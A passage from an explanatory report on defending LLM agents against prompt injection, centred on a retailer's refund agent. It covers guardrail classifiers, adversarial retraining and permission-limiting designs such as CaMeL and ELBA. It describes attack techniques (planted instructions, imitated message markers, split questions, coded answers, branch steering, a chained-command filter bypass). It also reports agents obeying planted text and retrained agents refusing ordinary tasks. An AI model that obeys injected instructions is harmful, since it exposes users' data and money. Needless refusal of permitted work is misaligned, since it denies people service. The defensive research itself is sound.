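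Agents run these checks repeatedly, which can slow them down. In tests by He and colleagues, PromptGuard added 0.7 to 1.1 seconds to tasks that took 3.5 to 7.7 seconds without it. More elaborate guardrails can be far slower, and one in the robot study made tasks take about 20 times as long. Llama Guard made the robots slightly faster when it checked their plans, perhaps because the tasks it wrongly blocked ended early.

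### When blocking the attack also blocks the customer

A guardrail can stop nearly every attack and still leave the agent useless. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported testing PromptGuard on an agent that ran the small open model Qwen3-4B. The attack, ChatInject, imitated the markers that separate messages in the model's input. The researchers planted it in tool outputs across 420 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals.

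| | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed under attack | Users' tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |

With PromptGuard, the attack succeeded only once, but the agent completed 16.19 percent of users' tasks, about half as many as with no guardrail. False alarms can't explain the drop, because PromptGuard did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

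He and colleagues attribute the loss to the application discarding the entire tool output after an alert, including the data the agent needs. If the customer's email contains her order number, a description of the crack and a planted instruction, the agent loses all three, so it can't obey the attacker or process the refund.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the shop therefore only needs to write text that triggers the guardrail, without deceiving the LLM. For example, an outside seller could put suspicious wording in a product's name. The agent would then discard every order record for that product, and customers couldn't return it.

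The retailer could instead remove only the planted text, as DataFilter does. Attacks its developers wrote by hand to deceive it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. But such a filter can also delete something the customer meant to say, or leave part of the attack in place. The retailer could also ask the customer to repeat the details in the chat, or pass the case to an employee, which takes longer but still lets her get the refund.

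PromptGuard was also much less effective against another attack in the same test that used knowledge of the agent's tools. It reduced that attack's success rate from 41.90 percent to 31.19 percent. Qwen3-4B is a weak model, so a stronger agent would probably complete more tasks overall, but it still couldn't use an order number that the application had thrown away.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

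Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the guardrails on its own models. Its constitutional classifiers screen for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The constitution is a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. An LLM uses the list to generate many harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that developers can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating new examples.

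The first version used one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's answer as it appeared. It reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. It also increased computation by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

Attackers got past the earlier pair of classifiers by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange" classifier that reads the question and answer together. It worked better but used 50 percent more compute. To reduce this, they put a lighter classifier in front of it, which they later replaced with a linear probe.

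In the final version, the probe monitors every conversation and averages its scores over successive tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal.

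| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier pair | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then both scores combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

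The savings in computing are very large, and Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1 percent. The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but in the researchers' own comparison the earlier design refused only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. Serious jailbreaks were also too rare for a precise comparison. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

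Anthropic's filters became much stricter with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because that model was much better at hacking. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected the filters to switch fewer than 5 percent of sessions to an older model, but users, including an immunologist who had used standard cancer terms, soon complained of many false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable 5 later answered it normally.

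These classifiers would do little to reduce the refund agent's main risks, since an email that requests an undeserved refund has nothing to do with weapons. The two-stage design could still help the retailer, with a small classifier in place of the probe.

### Adaptive attackers and the case for filters

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of 12 published defences failed against adaptive attackers. Most of the detection rates above come from tests with fixed attacks, so guardrails would probably catch a smaller share of a determined attacker's attempts.

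Defenders reply that a filter attackers can break can still be useful, because it stops common attacks, makes attacks harder and produces alerts. The evidence that filters stop common attacks is strong. In He and colleagues' test, PromptGuard reduced the success rate of two simple attacks from about 25 percent to zero. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an output filter alone prevented every leak of secret text across 15,000 attacks. Blocking a secret the developer knows in advance is easier than recognising a false promise about a refund. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader defence.

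There is also reasonable evidence that filters make attacks take more work. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a method that worked on all eight test questions. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues used two such disguises on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. However, experts outside the testing programme found general jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Even a little extra work may deter an attacker who wants one fraudulent refund, because they have less to gain than someone seeking weapons instructions.

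The evidence on alerts is more limited. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. The assessment can alert Anthropic's reviewers but doesn't block anything. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The other classifier may have missed some harmful conversations too, and these figures measure only agreement with it, not how many attacks the alerts helped to stop.

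Alerts should be more informative when the retailer counts them by account. If an attacker makes 20 attempts from one account and the guardrail flags half of them, the account will produce about 10 alerts. An honest customer who sends five messages, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing three or more. Some honest customers will produce more alerts than this estimate suggests because their usual way of writing triggers the guardrail. Counting also does little against an attacker who sends each planted email from a new address, since each address produces at most one alert.

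## Retraining a model on the attacks that worked

Adversarial training means training a model further on attacks that worked, so that it learns to resist them. Unlike a guardrail, it changes the main LLM's weights. Done well, it makes most known attacks fail and leaves an agent almost as useful as before. It protects less well against attacks unlike those in the training data, and collecting more attacks doesn't always help. It requires access to the weights, which for most applications only the model's developer has.

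### From a successful attack to a changed model

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent for a refund on her cracked kettle. The agent needs the delivery date from the courier's delivery note, but the note also contains a planted instruction to email the customer's address to an outsider. In a test, the agent follows that instruction.

To train on this failure, the developers save the whole conversation, including the planted text. They then write or generate the response the agent should have given, which is to take the date from the note, ignore the instruction and process the refund. Next, they adjust the weights to make the model more likely to respond this way. Finally, they test the new model on attacks and tools left out of training, and on ordinary requests.

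The correct response to a jailbreak is to refuse. Here, refusing would stop the attack but leave an honest customer without her refund. If the training examples teach the model to stop whenever its input contains suspicious text, it will look very secure in any test that counts only successful attacks.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 this way. The researchers generated varied conversations containing private data, such as passport numbers, and used automated attackers to find text that made Gemini leak it. An LLM then wrote thousands more attacks, using the successful ones as examples. To get correct responses, the researchers reran the attacked conversations with a warning in the prompt and kept the responses in which Gemini ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.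 Training on these responses taught Gemini to behave as if the warning were there.

### Three ways to update the model

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy a recorded response. Let aₜ be the action the agent took at step t when there was no attack, and Hₜ the same conversation up to that step with the attack added. Training reduces:

loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | Hₜ)

The correct action adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. This method's weakness is that the model trains only on the recorded path, so it gets no feedback on what to do after a different first step.

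Preference training takes two responses to the same attacked conversation and makes the one that serves the user more likely relative to the one that obeys the attacker. Developers trained the open model Meta-SecAlign-70B this way. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), prewritten attack templates failed completely against this model, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 21.88 percent of the time.

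In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and earns a reward for good ones. He and colleagues use this reward:

r = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The refund agent therefore earns 1 only if the refund goes through and the customer's address stays private. It earns 0 if it leaks the address, but also if it ignores the planted text and then gives up on the refund, so the reward doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

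Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can make an agent too cautious. He and colleagues measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks agents completed before and after retraining. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, completed 40.21 percent before retraining, 29.90 percent after reinforcement learning on one collection of attacks, and 15.46 percent after supervised fine-tuning on the same collection. Qwen3-4B fell from 61.86 percent to 54.64 percent after reinforcement learning and to 49.48 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

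### When more successful attacks did not help

He et al. tested whether a better attacker produces a better-defended model. They used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and collected 4,282.

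The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested each copy against three unseen attack methods on 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised fine-tuning. For each copy, the table gives the success rate of the unseen method that worked best. The last column is for PIPETTE, their own attack tool.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
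|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. Only the first gap is large; the others are one or two tasks. Even the first could be chance, since two equally robust models would differ by this much in roughly 6 percent of such tests. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks than the PISmith copy (54.64 against 60.82 percent), so part of its extra resistance may come from acting less often in general. The results are good evidence that doubling an attacker's success rate doesn't reliably improve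 the defence, but weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept rewording a few strategies, a common weakness of trained attackers. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist one strategy but remain vulnerable to others.

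### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE tries to measure variety by strategy instead of wording. For each successful attack, an LLM writes a short explanation of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A second model turns each explanation into a list of numbers. The program then looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations, by minimising:

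½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Each column of X represents one explanation, each column of D represents one strategy, and Γ records how much of each strategy an explanation uses. The first term penalises poor reproductions of the explanations. The second penalises using many strategies, so each explanation is a mixture of only a few. Typical strategies are pretending that the current task is complete and making the attacker's request look like an item on the agent's to-do list.

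When the attacker model writes a new attack, an LLM grader scores how fully the known strategies explain it, from 0 to 1. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 minus this score, so more original attacks earn more. Failed attacks earn no extra reward, because otherwise the attacker model could earn it by writing nonsense. The program rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies, so reusing one earns almost no extra reward.

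The researchers checked their explanation of the PISmith result by using the same score to measure how well each tool's collection of strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two rounds, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit their explanation, but nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that low variety is the only cause.

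Training on PIPETTE's attacks also produced the strongest defence in all four settings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and the tools sampled attacks differently. But quantity alone seems unlikely to explain the result, given how little PISmith's extra attacks helped.

### Judging each token

The second half of PIPETTE retrains the agent while trying to keep it useful. The agent learns to check, before each tool call, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned call serves a goal the user authorised. The retailer's agent could then take a delivery date from the courier's note while ignoring any new task in it.

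PIPETTE also scores individual tokens, because a single reward for the whole task can't show where the agent went wrong. During training, the developers know exactly which text is the attack. They can therefore compute how likely the model would be to produce each token if someone had told it to ignore that text, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

token score = log [P(token | told to ignore the attack) / P(token | told to obey it)]

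Suppose the refund agent starts to write a refund call. If the first token has a probability of 0.6 under the safe instruction and 0.1 under the unsafe one, its score is log 6, or about 1.8. A token from the outsider's email address might have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5, for a score of about −3.2. Training subtracts the average score, caps extreme values, and then makes tokens like the first more likely and tokens like the second less likely. Both instructions quote the attack in the same format, so most effects of the format cancel out in the score.

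Most of the improvement in security came from the simpler reward, which is based on outcomes alone. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced the success rate of ChatInject, the attack that imitates message markers, from 46.19 to 3.57 percent. Adding the reasoning checks and token scores lowered the rate further, to 1.43 percent. These additions improved usefulness more, raising the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 45.48 to 58.10 percent.

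### How well the retrained agents held up

Fixed attacks almost never worked on agents trained with the full method. On AgentDojo, they succeeded 0.48 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B and 0.43 percent against Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often. He and colleagues tested two, TAP and an evolutionary search, each with about 250 attempts per task, on the same 40 tasks as before.

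| Model and defence | TAP succeeded | Evolutionary search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD (a rival training method) | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.78% |
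| GPT-OSS-20B, only its developer's training | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.48% |

These are large reductions with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. Under attack, however, Qwen3.6-27B completed 87.5 to 90 percent of users' tasks with PIPETTE, down from 97.5 percent without it.

The success rates are hard to apply to other agents. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so an average task should be safer. The 4 successes out of 40 are consistent with a true rate from about 3 to 24 percent. The attacker model had only 4 billion weights, and its prompts contained nothing aimed at PIPETTE's two checks, so a stronger attacker with prompts designed to get past them might succeed more often. The training and test benchmarks also share some tools and have some similar attacker goals.

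All the models are fairly small, with at most 27 billion weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which attacks transferred poorly between open models and the leading commercial ones. A developer could still reward new attack strategies, but would need to collect attacks on its own model. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, so they could not have found any weaknesses that the retraining created.

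### What developers report about their own models

Large developers now repeat this cycle. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that tries each attack on a simulated copy of the Atlas browser agent and reads the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one case, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on a new class of attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's written instructions. OpenAI still considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

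By July 2026, OpenAI was training an attacker and a group of defending models together, so that each had to keep improving. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05 percent of the attacker's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no rise in needless refusals. Indirect injections, which matter more for an agent that reads strangers' emails, worked in 3.77 percent of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

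The table compares newer models with older ones, using figures from Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fixed attacks | 92% (Gemini 2.0) | 18% (Gemini 2.5) | Attacked prompts |
| Google, adaptive attack through a calendar | 100% (Gemini 2.0) | 94.6% (Gemini 2.5) | Test conversations, using the best attack found |
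| OpenAI, its own indirect attacks | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | Attempts |
| Gray Swan's attacks on OpenAI's models | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Success within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan's attacks on Anthropic's models | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Opus 5) | Success within 15 attempts |

Google's two results show that a fixed test can mislead. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive attacks. The calendar attack was the worst case, and the training had included email tools but no calendar tools. Across all six combinations of attack and tool, the attack success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points.

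OpenAI's failures also fell much more on its own test, to about an eighteenth of their earlier level, than on Gray Swan's, where they fell to about a third. The two tests count success differently, which may explain some of the difference. But OpenAI's test uses attacks from the same family of attacker models that OpenAI trains against, so Gray Swan's test is probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The two Gray Swan rows may not use the same set of attacks, so they don't show which developer is ahead.

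None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial training, because each newer model differs from the older one in many other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with and without improved safeguards, after using reinforcement learning to train its models on attacks planted in simulated web pages. Attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent with the safeguards. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards reduced the rate from 13.8 to 1.9 percent, so adding them to the older model helped more than switching to the newer one.

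Anthropic later reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. Gray Swan's strongest attacker succeeded in most of its attempts against the same model in coding settings, so a perfect score in one setting doesn't reliably predict results in others.

### What a company can do with a rented model

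The retailer can't retrain a model it rents, but it can choose one that its developer has trained well. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques its tests covered, how the agent held up over hundreds of attack attempts, and how often it still finished its job. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic published success rates for repeated attempts, and results with safeguards on and off.

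The retailer can also change the prompt. In Google's calendar test, a warning not to reveal private information reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 100 to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0, which had no special training, and from 94.6 to 6.2 percent on Gemini 2.5. In this test, the short warning protected the model far better than retraining did. The warning's position seems to matter. The researchers placed it after the untrusted content, while a description of such attacks placed earlier in the prompt helped only slightly.

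But the warning forbade the same behavior the test measured. A refund agent that never reveals private information couldn't confirm the address for a replacement kettle, and the warning might not prevent a fraudulent refund. The retailer would have to write its own version and test it on both attacks and ordinary requests. Broader changes can also help. In August 2025, Anthropic reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 percent with measures that included better system prompts and a ban on some kinds of website.

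A retailer with machine learning staff could instead switch to an open model and retrain it. Work by He and colleagues used only open models and standard data-centre processors. But the Llama results above show that a simple approach could leave the retailer with an agent that resists attacks but completes less than half as many ordinary tasks.

OpenAI used a trained attacker to test a vending machine agent in its office. Andon Labs built the agent and runs it as a live business. The attacker practised on a simulated copy, then used its best attack on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed, to buy a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

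## Limiting what a deceived application can do

Some attacks will get past any filter or training method, so a company also has to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. Ordinary software can enforce these limits even when the LLM follows the attacker's instructions. They are the most dependable protection against theft of money and data, but strict limits prevent some useful work, and they do little to prevent false answers.

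OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends judging an agent by the worst outcome it can produce without another, independent decision. For the retailer's agent, that might be a large refund to a stranger or an email containing someone else's address. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a refund limit belongs in the payment function.

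### Limits on the refund and email tools

| Limit | Refund tool | Email tool | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | Refunds go only to the original card | Replies go only to the address on the account | A refund to the right card that the policy forbids |
| Separate credentials for each customer | The payment system rejects other customers' orders | Searches return only this customer's emails | Fraud through the attacker's own account or a stolen one |
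| Spending caps | $200 per refund and $2,000 per day | Five emails per conversation | Many small thefts below the cap |
| Isolated execution | The agent's code cannot open the payment database | The agent's code cannot open the mail server | Misuse of the tools themselves |
| Restricted outgoing connections | The tool connects only to the payment provider | Emails contain no outside images or links | Leaks through an approved service or the reply itself |
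| Human approval | An employee approves refunds above $100 | An employee approves unusual replies | Approval by someone who did not look closely |

A credential is a password or key that lets software use another system. The retailer could restrict the agent to the logged-in customer's orders by issuing a credential at login that works only for those orders and soon expires. OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the text the LLM reads. It warns that stopping an agent may not cancel credentials it has already received, so the retailer must be able to stop the agent and cancel its credentials.

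Spending caps make the worst case easy to calculate. With a cap of $2,000 a day, a fraud that goes unnoticed for three days costs at most $6,000. But an attacker could use up the cap every morning and leave honest customers waiting. A payment can also be within the cap and still be inappropriate. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter a new contract.

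Isolation matters most for agents that run code. A sandbox blocks access to files and networks no matter what command the agent writes. Some products instead compare the text of each command with a list of rules. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a March 2026 fault in the coding agent Claude Code. When the agent joined several commands together, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands.

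Restrictions on outgoing connections can also fail to stop data sent through an approved service. EchoLeak used a Microsoft service that was on the approved list, so the retailer has to check what each approved service can forward.

Human approval works best when it is rare and specific. If each refund takes a minute to review, checking 400 a day takes almost seven hours, while checking only the 20 that exceed the threshold takes 20 minutes and gives the employee time to compare each with the order. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected record and the destination. Requiring approval for an outgoing email does not stop the agent from reading private records before the review.

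People who approve requests all day may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Microsoft's red team exploited it repeatedly, as described earlier. Expertise is only a partial defence. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

### How CaMeL works

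These limits still let a planted email misuse whatever the agent has permission to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to stop the email from choosing the agent's actions at all. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one LLM for planning and another for reading untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which would handle a refund for the cracked kettle roughly as follows:

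1. The planning LLM reads the customer's chat request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches her latest email, extracts the order number, pays the refund and sends a confirmation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email as a variable, so the planning LLM never sees the text.
3. To get the order number, the interpreter gives the email to a second LLM that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
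4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the email inherits the email's tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags. The policy can allow or deny the call, and the application can ask the user about doubtful cases.

A planted instruction can't add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger, because the program is already written. It could still make the second LLM return a false order number or email address, which was a weakness of Willison's original proposal. In CaMeL, the tags show that the address came from an untrusted email, so a policy can block sending private data to it.

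### What CaMeL loses on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has become the standard test for such designs. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Testers pair each task with each attacker goal from the same setting, then measure how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 949 pairs.

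The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Tests from 2026 support the claim about security but also show that CaMeL leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival system SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it, so a better-tuned version might complete more. However, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall but lost the most ordinary tasks on four of five models.

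One reason for the losses is that the planning LLM has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. Writing these descriptions takes some engineering work, but a company only has to redo one when that tool's format changes.

Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text are harder to protect. Suppose the customer writes, "Please sort out the problem in my email." She might need a refund, a replacement or a new delivery address, but the planning LLM can't read the email. It can write branches for possible requests in advance, but it can't add more once the program starts.

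*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark do, and they also include legitimate instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on this benchmark.

Strict policies further reduce the number of tasks completed. Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both systems enforced policies, but only about 15 percent more when neither did.

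Better models may lose less performance when they have to plan in advance. On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so a company that needs such policies would probably see a larger drop.

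### The assumptions behind CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add new actions to the program. The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter and a trustworthy user request. In a public support chat, the customer may be the attacker, and the planning LLM would turn a fraudulent request into a program. CaMeL could protect an honest customer from an email planted by someone else, but the retailer would still need refund limits to protect itself from its customers.

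Untrusted text can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program waives the return when an email says the kettle is broken, a false email would trigger the waiver. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advert could send their agent to an attacker's website, because its plan already included closing cookie notices.

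Planning in advance also made that agent complete fewer tasks, because it couldn't predict what would appear on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 of the test's tasks without protection. The protected version completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first attempt.

The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL. One agent read job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent included a summary of them in its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction the researchers had planted in the database, so it wrote a program that emailed the details to an outsider.

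The researchers then split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Applying CaMeL to each agent cut this to 0.2 percent, and every remaining successful attack used this weakness. No attacks succeeded after the researchers made agents pass untrusted values separately from instructions.

Someone also has to write correct policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. If the retailer's policy treats every address in an order record as trusted, an attacker who can edit the record can redirect a message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies other gaps, including manipulated output and side channels (indirect leaks of information, for example through how long a program takes to run).

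CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the planning LLM's program before it runs. The retailer could use it to require the customer's confirmation before every refund. If a program breaks the rule, the checker gives the LLM an example of the violation, and the LLM tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

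### A design that reads before it acts

ELBA lets its LLM read data, decide what to do next and write another program, whereas CaMeL needs to plan everything in advance. A type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that contain forbidden kinds of operation. When the agent reads untrusted data, ELBA reduces the agent's permissions to those of the data's source. An agent that has read a stranger's email could therefore do only what the retailer would let the stranger do.

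Zhou and colleagues tested this design assuming that the attack had already deceived the LLM. Whenever the part of the agent that reads data received a planted instruction, they removed its real task and gave it only the attacker's text. ELBA blocked all 735 attacks on each of four models when it used policies, but up to 42 percent succeeded when it did not. This is strong evidence that the limits work even when the LLM obeys the attacker. However, the policies reduced the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent.

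### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler rule without building a new system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers harmful changes, such as a fraudulent refund that leaks no data.

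The retailer's agent has all three properties. The retailer could remove the first by replacing emails and free-text chat with a form that offers fixed choices, but customers could then no longer explain unusual problems. It could remove the second by limiting the agent to general questions about products. It could remove the third by having the agent draft refunds and replies for an employee to approve. Meta suggests a similar step for a travel assistant, which asks for confirmation before booking or paying a deposit.

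Willison praised the rule for covering changes as well as data theft, but soon criticized it in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram labels an agent safe if it reads untrusted input and can change things but has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Willison points out that such an agent can still do harm. For example, a planted review might lead it to post false prices on the shop's website. Meta could reply that the website is a sensitive system, but then the rule depends heavily on how broadly a company defines "sensitive".

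The rule also applies only within a session, which leaves a gap because memory poisoning works across sessions. To close it, a company using the rule has to treat stored memories as untrustworthy input. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, false information in its answers or users who confirm requests without reading them. It also acknowledges that the rule will be hard to apply to some background agents, for which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

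### Why limits do little about false answers

Permissions can't block false answers while allowing true ones, because the agent sends both with the same tool to the same recipient. An offensive reply to a customer also needs no special access.

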